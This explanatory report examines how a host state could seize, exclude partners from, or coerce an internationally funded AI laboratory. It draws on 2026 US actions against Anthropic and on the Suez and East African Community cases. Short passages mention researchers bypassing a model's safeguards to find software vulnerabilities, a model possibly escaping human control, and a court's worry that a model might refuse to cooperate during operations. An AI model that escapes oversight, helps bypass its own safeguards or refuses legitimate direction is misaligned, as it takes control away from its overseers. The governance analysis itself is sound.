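# Host-state seizure of internationally governed AI projects: the risk and the protections

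## What a joint AI project is and what its host state could take

A joint AI project develops advanced artificial intelligence with funding and oversight from several governments, either through an organisation created by treaty or through a company. Any country where the project has its seat, staff or data centres is a host state. The host runs the local police and courts and issues permits, so it has powers over the project that the other partners lack.

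Suppose nine countries fund an AI laboratory and one of them hosts it. The arrangement suits them all for some years, until the laboratory trains a model that can do most of its researchers' work. The host's government concludes that sole control of the model is worth more than the partnership, including the partners' money and future goodwill. The model is stored on machines that the host's police can reach within an hour. The other eight governments have only a treaty and any practical safeguards they built in beforehand.

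No project like this is running today. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), promises more than €1 billion for the first phase. The seven states also plan to give it 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. That equals roughly 11,400 chips running continuously. The largest private developers work with clusters of 100,000 or more, so EFAI is unlikely to tempt a host state to seize it soon. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. A consortium of states will own the laboratory,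 but the founders have not yet said which sites will supply the computing, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

Two other recent ventures sound similar but are not joint projects of this kind. The World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026, is a cooperation and governance body, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), not a shared laboratory. The European Commission's own "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, became a scheme called RAISE. Its work will be spread across Europe rather than based in one place, as Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* explains.

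### The main proposals

None of the larger designs has been built. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, in a neutral location such as Singapore. Though no longer current, the proposal is still the clearest example of a project housed entirely in one facility, and therefore in one host state.

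*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be EU and EEA states, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and it would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI", which borrows from the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network from a headquarters in Washington. Forethought uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would fund the work and hire one or more companies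 to do it. Forethought published the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would leave development to one or more companies whose shares governments and private investors worldwide could buy. The host government would regulate these companies and bind itself not to take them over. The partners would be shareholders and need no founding treaty, but they would face the same risk of seizure by the host, which Bostrom discusses at length.

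### Seizure, exclusion and coercion

Seizure means that the host state takes control of the project's assets against its partners' will, by law or by force. A parliament might pass a nationalisation act, or soldiers might occupy the data centre before the state provides a legal basis. Forethought warns that its own plan carries this risk, because the United States could take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI.

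Exclusion is less visible, because the host leaves the project in place but cuts partners or their nationals off from it. For example, the host's export office might rule that foreign researchers may no longer see the code, while the laboratory goes on working under the same name. American law already has such tools for the defence industry. According to Bostrom, they control what technical information a contractor may share with foreign nationals, and they can cap foreign investors' holdings or restrict their votes and their access to information. Governments also worry about exclusion on a larger scale. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year (HotNews.ro, *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*). She was talking about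 technology in general. A partner in a joint project would have more to lose, because it would have paid for the technology it could no longer use.

A host coerces a project when it uses its power over permits, staff, supplies or courts to change what the project does. It might withhold the permit for a new data centre until the project agrees to train a model for the host's intelligence service. Coercion is a familiar problem in trade. The American-led Pax Silica initiative set out in 2025 to reduce what the State Department called "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who can use that reliance to apply pressure. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration calling for coordinated action against economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A host has the same kind of leverage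 as a supplier, and a project cannot easily switch to another host.

Coercion is also the hardest of these acts to identify, because a responsible host does many of the same things. In Bostrom's model, the host government may block a product to protect the public and may insist on vetting technical staff to keep out spies. A host may issue the same order, citing the same statute, whether it is stopping a training run for safety or to extract a concession, so the partners would have to prove its motive.

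Expropriation is the legal term for a state's taking of property, either openly, as in nationalisation, or through measures with the same effect. Bostrom proposes that the host also renounce special punitive taxes and forced sales by foreign shareholders, and he warns that investors may fear "de facto expropriation" from a government with so many regulatory tools. Seizure will normally count as expropriation, but exclusion may not. If a partner government keeps its shares but its engineers lose their access, it has lost most of what it joined for, yet it may struggle to show that anyone took its property. A founding agreement that guards only against expropriation might therefore not protect partners from exclusion.

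### What the host could take

The chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them, are usually called compute. Large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips working as one system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developers generally put these chips close together because communication over distance reduces efficiency. Nobody can hide such an installation or move it quickly. Sastry and colleagues add that because chips are physical, it is possible to deny users access to them, which they count as an advantage for governments that want to regulate AI. In a joint project, whoever controls the building has this advantage.

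A captured data centre still needs a great deal of power, as well as cooling, spare parts and technicians who know the site. Power will seldom be an obstacle, because it probably comes from the host's own grid. Replacement chips and experienced people are harder to find. The host can also give back the chips and buildings, and the partners can see that it has done so, which matters in a dispute.

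Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a full copy and enough compute can run it. Training can take months and a great deal of money, but the result is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can move in about four and a half hours. Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as goods that are easy to share and that one user does not use up for the next. The host can therefore take the model without depriving its partners of it, and if it copies the files secretly, the partners may never find out. Nor can anyone reverse the taking, because even if a later government handed over every drive it could find, the partners could not be sure that no copy remained.

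A host state that takes over a working site may get both the model weights and the compute at the same time. The two are most valuable together, because a state with the weights but few chips can run the model only on a small scale, and a state with a data centre but no weights has to train its own model.

The staff know how to build the next model, and no host can copy that knowledge quickly. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as other researchers already had. A host that kept the weights but lost the staff would have a model that slowly fell behind. But the host can put pressure on staff, because foreigners need its residence permits and its own nationals are subject to its secrecy laws. The host can also end up controlling protections that the project wrote for itself.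 Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that scientists sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, which a state, most likely the host, would have to enforce.

Staff can also go home or refuse to work, and their governments can recall them. Forethought lists threats that could bring the United States into a joint project, including a ban by other countries on their citizens working for American AI projects. Partners could make the same threat against a host that had seized a joint project.

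Outside supplies are mostly beyond the host's reach, which makes them the partners' best material leverage. A small number of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits onto silicon. Forethought chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members because they are essential to this supply chain and could refuse to sell chips or lithography machines. An embargo works slowly, however, because the chips already in the host's data centres would keep running and the model weights are already there. It would matter much less to a host that believes the next few months will be decisive than to one planning decades ahead. The partners may also depend on the host. Bostrom points out that the United States has its own influence over the semiconductor supply chain and could use it to hold rivals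 back.

### Why compensation may not repair the loss

The usual remedy for expropriation is money. A court or tribunal values the property and orders the state to pay. For a mine or a refinery, this can come close to fully compensating the owner, who can buy another one.

Partners who had lost an advanced AI model might be unable to buy a replacement. If the project had a monopoly, as MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both propose, there would be no other seller and no market price. The tribunal would have to value a technology whose worth depends on what the host does with it over the following years. Arbitration between a state and its investors commonly takes years, while Forethought thinks that even the ability to pause development for a few months could be hugely valuable at the critical stage. By the time the tribunal made an award, the host might have used the model to build its successor.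 It might also have grown strong enough to ignore the award, because collecting from a state depends on how much pressure others can put on it.

The partners would also lose their influence over the model. Under Forethought's plan, the founding states have a say in what values the model follows, when it goes into use and who may have a copy. Compensation would not restore that influence, which may be the whole reason for joining for a government that fears domination by the host.

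Bostrom offers the best opposing argument, though he does not apply it to damages. If advanced AI makes the world astronomically rich, even a very small share of the gains would satisfy almost any material want. A host could then take everything, pay its former partners a small share of the proceeds and leave them far richer than before. But Bostrom also notes that many actors care about their position relative to others, and no amount of wealth can satisfy that concern. National security is largely a matter of relative position, so this objection carries more weight with governments than with ordinary investors. Compensation is still worth including in the agreement because it makes seizure more expensive and might work well enough for a project whose models are useful but not decisive.

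### Two dangers

The legal questions matter because a seizure could give one country sole control of very capable AI. Forethought wants no single state to control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it sees a risk of world dictatorship. It expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than any one democracy, since each member would fear being overpowered by the others and so demand checks and balances. A seizure would remove those checks. Control by the host may also mean control by a few people within its government. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, while vice president, did not know about it until Roosevelt died.

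The other fear is that nobody would be entitled to stop a dangerous system. An international organisation usually has some immunity from the host's courts and from measures such as search and confiscation. A model in training might show signs that it could escape human control, and the partners might be unable to agree on what to do. The host's inspectors could reach the building fastest, but the immunity that protects the project from seizure could keep them out.

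The proposals differ on who can halt development. Bostrom leaves this power with the host government, which could even stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met certain safety standards. The partners have to trust the host to use this power only for safety. Hausenloy and colleagues place the power within the project, which would have constant oversight and the means to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. The partners then don't have to rely on the host's good faith in ordinary times, but a host that seized the facility would also take control of the means to abort training.

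## Listing the host's legal powers and how they were used on AI companies in 2026

A list of the host's legal powers should start from what the project needs to keep working, because searching the whole statute book for threats is impractical. The project needs staff in the building, chips, electricity, access to its own models, money from abroad and, in most designs, customers. For each of these, the partners' lawyers can ask which official could cut it off, under which statute, how soon the order would take effect, and whether a judge could suspend it before it did serious harm. The list should also include old emergency laws, such as the 1952 law that the Dutch government used in 2025 to override management decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia.

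The United States is a good example because in 2026 its government used or threatened to use several of these powers against one AI company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Power | Who can use it | How fast | What a court could do in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, including deemed exports | Commerce Department | The same day, by letter to one company | Very little, because Congress closed the usual route of challenge |
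| Defense Production Act | The president, and departments acting under his delegated authority | Days | Suspend an order that goes beyond the act, though judges tend to defer on defence needs |
| Foreign-investment review | A committee chaired by the Treasury, or the president for an outright block | About 105 days for a full case | Require a fair hearing, but not overturn the president's decision |
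| Security clearances | The department that granted them | The same day | Almost nothing on the merits |
| Procurement bans | Heads of departments | Four days in 2026, from announcement to formal order | Suspend the ban, if judges are willing to overrule a security claim |
| Visas and entry bans | State Department, Homeland Security, or the president by proclamation | The same day | Suspend a general ban within about a week, as judges did in 2017, but rarely help one applicant abroad |
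| Nationalisation by statute | Congress and the president | Usually months, but days in an emergency | Award compensation, probably years later |

Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company gives a foreign national there access to controlled technology, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can impose a restriction by writing to one company, without a vote or public notice. Companies usually challenge agency orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from it, so a challenger has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

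The Defense Production Act dates from 1950. It allows the president to put orders for national defence ahead of a company's other customers and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In a joint project, that could mean a data centre running the host's jobs first. The act also shields a company from damages when it breaks a contract in order to comply, so the partners might recover nothing from the contractor that ran the data centre. The original act included a power to requisition property outright, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The Biden administration used the act more mildly in 2023, to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

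Foreign-investment review matters most for a project set up as a company. A partner government that bought a substantial stake in an American AI developer would probably have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee can attach conditions to a deal, and it can review past deals that nobody submitted to it. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned wind farm company should have been shown the unclassified evidence against it, but the ruling came almost two years after President Obama ordered the company to sell. Partners would be safer getting clearance before they pay, because the committee can reopen an approved deal only on narrow grounds, such as false information.

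A host can withdraw a security clearance much faster than it grants one. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months to get its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that judges should generally not second-guess a refusal to grant a clearance. If a joint project takes on the host's classified work, or lets the host classify its research, the host's security officers will decide who may do that work.

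A president who takes over a company without a statute authorizing it has a weaker legal position. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. Getting the mills back after eight weeks was an adequate remedy for their owners, but eight weeks would be long enough for a government to copy every model in an AI laboratory.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

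Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. that Friday to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

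Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the department had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns other companies that a foreign employee can breach such an order indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that passes requests to the model.

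The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the government's reasons are known mainly through the company and the press. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards in the same way, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Amazon's cloud service also offers Anthropic's models to customers. If a joint project rents its computing, its supplier might likewise take a safety concern straight to the host.

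Anthropic disputed both the facts and the procedure. It said that in its own tests, less capable models, including its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it complied. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

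Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were just extreme security hawks. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. He had a point, since Anthropic had earlier said Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Its warnings gave the government a ready-made reason to act, and a joint project that published frank risk assessments would give its host one too.

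The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised officials early access to major new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two weeks had been used to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove.

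The filter addressed the government's stated complaint. The compute and the early access went beyond it, though Anthropic presents them as building on nearly two years of existing cooperation. There is support for calling the episode either safety regulation or coercion. It lasted 18 days. In its other dispute with the government that year, Anthropic waited 28 days for a ruling on an emergency motion, so a court moving at that speed would have ruled after the controls had ended.

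Officials can also ask a company to act without ordering it to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The table omits such requests because they need no statute and give a judge no order to suspend. They still put pressure on a company that knows an export letter could follow.

### The same order at a joint laboratory

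A hypothetical laboratory in the United States has 500 researchers, 350 of them citizens of partner states. Its director is Dutch, and nine governments have seats on its board. On a Friday evening, the Commerce Department sends it the letter that Anthropic received.

Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners among its users, so the Americans lost access too. The laboratory has personnel files, so it could exclude only the foreigners. By Monday the 150 Americans would be back at work on the model and the other 350 staff would be locked out of it. The director could not examine its test results. Eight of the nine governments could not send their own nationals to inspect it, and if the order also covered technical information, their board members would have to judge its merits without seeing the evidence. Partners abroad would lose any remote access. The host would have sole use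 of the model without buying or occupying anything, and it could achieve this exclusion with a single letter.

Permanent residence might not protect the staff. Ordinary deemed-export rules exempt lawful permanent residents, but Anthropic describes an order that covered "any foreign national" and mentions no such exemption. The department could also grant licenses for some nationalities and refuse them for others. If British researchers could return to work but German ones could not, the partners would find it harder to respond together.

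The founding agreement could require the laboratory to shut a model down for everyone whenever the host locks out any partner's staff. The host would then gain less from the order, at least as long as it was unwilling to enter the building and switch the machines back on. Losing most of the researchers would also hurt the host. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted after the June directive that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. The prospect of losing researchers will deter the host less once AI systems can do much of their work.

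The Anthropic case shows how quickly officials can act, but it cannot show whether a treaty would have stopped them, because Anthropic is a domestic company in which no foreign government had treaty rights. A headquarters agreement might make a joint project immune from such an order, and partner governments could retaliate in ways that a private company cannot. But a laboratory with no commercial users would have fewer domestic allies than Anthropic, whose American customers and investors had reason to want the models back.

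### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under rules that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind.

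Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with any federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

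At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can use it to force an AI developer to remove its safeguards.

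Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during the war with Iran. The court agreed to hear the case quickly but did not decide it until late September.

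In California, Anthropic won on almost every claim. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge also ruled that Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

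The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, while the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore saw no need to find bad intent. It accepted that the department had skipped a mandatory procedure but considered the error harmless. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court thought it reasonable to worry that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

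Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a serious case for the department's position, arguing that an armed force faces uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders cannot rely on software in their plans if its maker may object to how they use it. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the California court said the department was free to do, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

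Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

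The two courts interpreted different statutes, so Anthropic's victory in one did not protect it in the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once to create risks for the company and its customers. A useful list of host powers should therefore name each statute separately, because a single entry for "procurement bans" would miss the difference between the two cases.

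A procurement ban can harm a laboratory through its suppliers, even if the laboratory sells nothing to the host's army. A company that provides cloud computing or builds data centres may also have defence contracts, and Hegseth's order would have made such companies choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Partners would also want the project's charter to restrict military use of its models. Those restrictions could count against the project, because the D.C. Circuit has now accepted a supplier's restrictions as part of the evidence that the supplier is a risk.

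Partner governments might not be able to rely on the arguments that won in California. The D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that foreign states are not "persons" with a constitutional right to due process. A project incorporated in the United States would have rights of its own, but its managers, who live under the host's laws, would decide whether to use them.

### The debate on nationalising AI laboratories

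The government did not take ownership of Anthropic in either dispute. The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the far end of a range of government controls and expects Washington to move along that range in stages. Officials would first demand information, for example through model tests and reports on computing clusters. They would then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later draw laboratories into classified work and direct part of their capacity. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The article names four developments that could speed up the process: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a major training run that regulators discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock.

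Some of the first stage is already in place. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary route for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but rejected a licensing system. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further and mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes the bill as early contingency planning and concludes that "soft nationalization" has begun. That stretches the meaning of nationalisation a long way, because a regulated company can still refuse its government and sue, as Anthropic did, which a nationalised company cannot do.

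The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, always with similar arguments about safety, security and jobs. It argues against nationalisation but gives partners little help in predicting whether a government will resort to it.

The US government has also pursued ownership by gentler means. It took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed offering the government 5 per cent of his company and suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. By 1 December White House officials said that Trump's interest in a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, should be taken seriously.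 He had not raised the idea with the company, and his treasury secretary argued against it, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor.

Minority stakes matter for Bostrom's model because its partners are shareholders, even though they fall far short of seizure. A host could bargain for shares in return for permits or subsidies, and so gain votes without breaking a promise not to nationalise. The founding documents would need to cap the host's shareholding as well as forbid expropriation.

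Nationalising a joint project would also be easier in practice than nationalising a large technology company. The Cairo Review points out that the leading laboratories are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer platforms, so a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation and liability. A laboratory with one purpose and its own data centre would be much easier to absorb. Its main additional protection is that several governments would object. Even so, a host that wants control has little reason to begin with a bill in parliament, because that would give the partners weeks or months of warning, while an export order gives them none.

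China would be a different kind of host from the United States. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering", in which officials shape what private companies do without taking them over. They can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory model registration, compute allocation and informal guidance through Communist Party channels. Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, so it has less need to seize anything. It also has reason to hold back, because a laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing, if it lost its best engineers or answered mainly to bureaucrats.

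This is one publication's interpretation, and it concerns Chinese companies rather than an international project. Still, it points to a difficulty with listing a host's powers by statute. Such a list works best where officials must cite a law and a judge may check it, but informal guidance gives companies no order to challenge. Partners considering a host that relies on such guidance would have to study what its officials have asked of companies in the past and what happened to those that refused.

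## Checking the record of hosts that took shared assets

A host's legal powers determine what it could do to a joint AI project, but not whether hosts use such powers or how their partners fare afterwards. No state has taken a shared AI laboratory, so the evidence comes from older ventures: a canal, a regional transport network, a museum, the wartime atomic project and a uranium plant. In all five, the partners either had no immunity from the host or relied on an agreement that had stopped working.

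### The Suez Canal Company, 1956

The Suez Canal Company dug the canal between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea and ran it from Paris. French investors at first held 56 per cent of the shares and Egypt's ruler 44 per cent, according to *An International Company in Egypt*, a history of the firm. The British government bought the ruler's shares in 1875 and still held 44 per cent in 1956. By then 16 of the 32 directors were French, nine were British and five were Egyptian.

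The company had a formal right to run the canal until 1968, 99 years after it opened, but the rest of its legal position was weak. *Notes on the Suez Canal Problem*, background notes from 1956, quotes an 1866 agreement that made the company Egyptian, placed it under Egyptian law and sent its disputes with the government to Egyptian courts. An 1888 convention guaranteed free passage to ships of all nations, but it did not clearly guarantee that the company would keep running the canal. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations later relied on both points, arguing that Egypt could nationalise the company like any other Egyptian company and that doing so left the guarantee of free passage intact.

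British troops had protected the Suez Canal Company better than its contracts did. The last of them left Egypt on 13 June 1956, according to a chronology from CVCE, a research centre on European history. On 19 July the United States announced that it would not help pay for a dam at Aswan on the Nile. President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company a week later.

Nasser's law, reprinted in CVCE's *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (2001), transferred all the company's assets to the state and claimed to freeze those abroad. It promised shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange, but only after Egypt had received everything the company owned. It also forbade staff to leave their posts without permission and threatened those who did with prison and the loss of their pensions. Partners in an AI project who expect their engineers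 to walk out after a seizure should allow for a similar order.

Nasser said the canal could bring in $100 million a year, which would pay for the dam, according to Fox News' *AP Was There*. That figure was revenue before costs. Davenport (1956), in *The City-and Suez Shares Set an Example*, put the company's yearly dues at £37.3 million, or about $104 million, but its net profit at only £10.7 million, or about $30 million. At that rate, the profits would have taken more than 40 years to cover the dam's estimated cost of $1.3 billion, and Egypt would have received the canal in 1968 anyway. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the seizure well. Many Egyptians saw the company as a state within their state, so taking it over also had political value.

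The company encouraged its pilots to quit, but Egypt kept the canal running without them, according to EBSCO. British and French forces landed in early November but stopped almost at once under American and Soviet threats (CVCE, *The Suez Crisis*). The United States, Britain and France also froze Egyptian assets. The US treasury secretary, Robert Anderson, thought in September 1957 that the American freeze did Egypt no financial harm (Rockwell, 1957, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, September 23, 1957*). By the following spring, however, Time reported that Nasser felt the loss of $280 million frozen in the United States and Britain. The freeze gave Washington something to trade. The British foreign secretary told parliament on 23 April 1958 that the United States would consider lifting it if Egypt and the company settled (Hansard, 1958). Egypt and the company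 reached terms six days later, and the US Treasury Department (1958) revoked its controls the day after that.

Egypt and Britain had asked the World Bank to help with the claims (World Bank, 2016). Under the terms, printed in Hansard's *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement*, Egypt owed the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds (about £29 million sterling), without interest, in instalments running to January 1964. The British government's shares alone had been worth about that much the day before the seizure, according to Hansard (1957).

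But the company also kept everything it owned outside Egypt, and it had prepared for this. Davenport estimated its liquid assets abroad at more than £40 for each capital share, which had been trading at £73. *An International Company in Egypt* describes how the directors built up these reserves. In 1952 they registered eight million Egyptian pounds of pension money in Tangier, mainly to protect it from nationalisation, and in 1955 they created a French subsidiary with a capital of seven billion francs. After losing the canal, the company survived as an investment firm.

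Egypt's standing with lenders recovered quickly. In December 1959 the World Bank agreed to lend it $56.5 million to improve the canal, according to JTA's *World Bank Officially Announces $56,500,000 Loan to Egypt for Suez* (1959). A host studying this case might reasonably conclude that it could seize an asset, pay part of its value over several years and borrow against it soon afterwards.

### The East African Community, 1977

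Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda ran their railways, harbours, airline, and post and telephone services through the jointly owned corporations of the East African Community, under a 1967 treaty. The railways and the airline had their headquarters in Nairobi, the harbours in Dar es Salaam and the postal service in Kampala. Each country therefore hosted some of the shared property.

The treaty left the most serious disputes to the three presidents. That arrangement stopped working after Idi Amin took power in Uganda in 1971, because Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him. Kenya and Tanzania were also quarrelling over money. The preamble to the treaty that later revived the community, in a copy held by the World Trade Institute, lists weak political will and the unequal sharing of benefits among the causes of its collapse. In early 1977 Kenya launched its own airline and Tanzania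 closed the border between them. Each government then kept the aircraft, locomotives, wagons and buildings it could reach.

It took seven years to divide them. The three states engaged a Swiss mediator, Victor Umbricht, who spent years establishing what the corporations had owned and where it was. They based their agreement of 14 May 1984 on the findings of Umbricht (1981), in *The mediator East African Community consolidated Report of the Mediator*. The text appears in Parliament of Uganda's *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (2024), with these figures for net assets, at the exchange rate of June 1977:

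| State | Held on its soil | Share under the agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $746 million (52%) | $602 million (42%) | $145 million too much |
| Tanzania | $505 million (35%) | $458 million (32%) | $46 million too much |
| Uganda | $181 million (13%) | $372 million (26%) | $191 million too little |

According to the agreement, the shares reflect both the location of the assets and the states' common ownership of them. They fall roughly halfway between equal thirds and what each state already held. So even after mediation, Kenya got a larger share because more of the property was within its borders.

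Kenya and Tanzania had to make up Uganda's shortfall, but they could pay in goods, services or investment as well as in hard currency. They owed 7 per cent interest on the balance only from the date of signature, so Uganda received no interest for the seven years it had in effect gone without half its share. The states' creditors probably helped bring about the deal, because some of the community's loans carried guarantees that made each state liable for the whole debt. The agreement ended those guarantees and left each state liable only for its own portion. In September 2024, forty years after the signing, Uganda's government was still asking parliament to give the agreement the force of law at home.

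This case suggests that spreading a joint AI project across countries would not be enough to protect it. Placing a headquarters in each capital did not stop the partners from taking the assets nearby, and it made the community easier to break up.

### The Palestine Archaeological Museum, 1966

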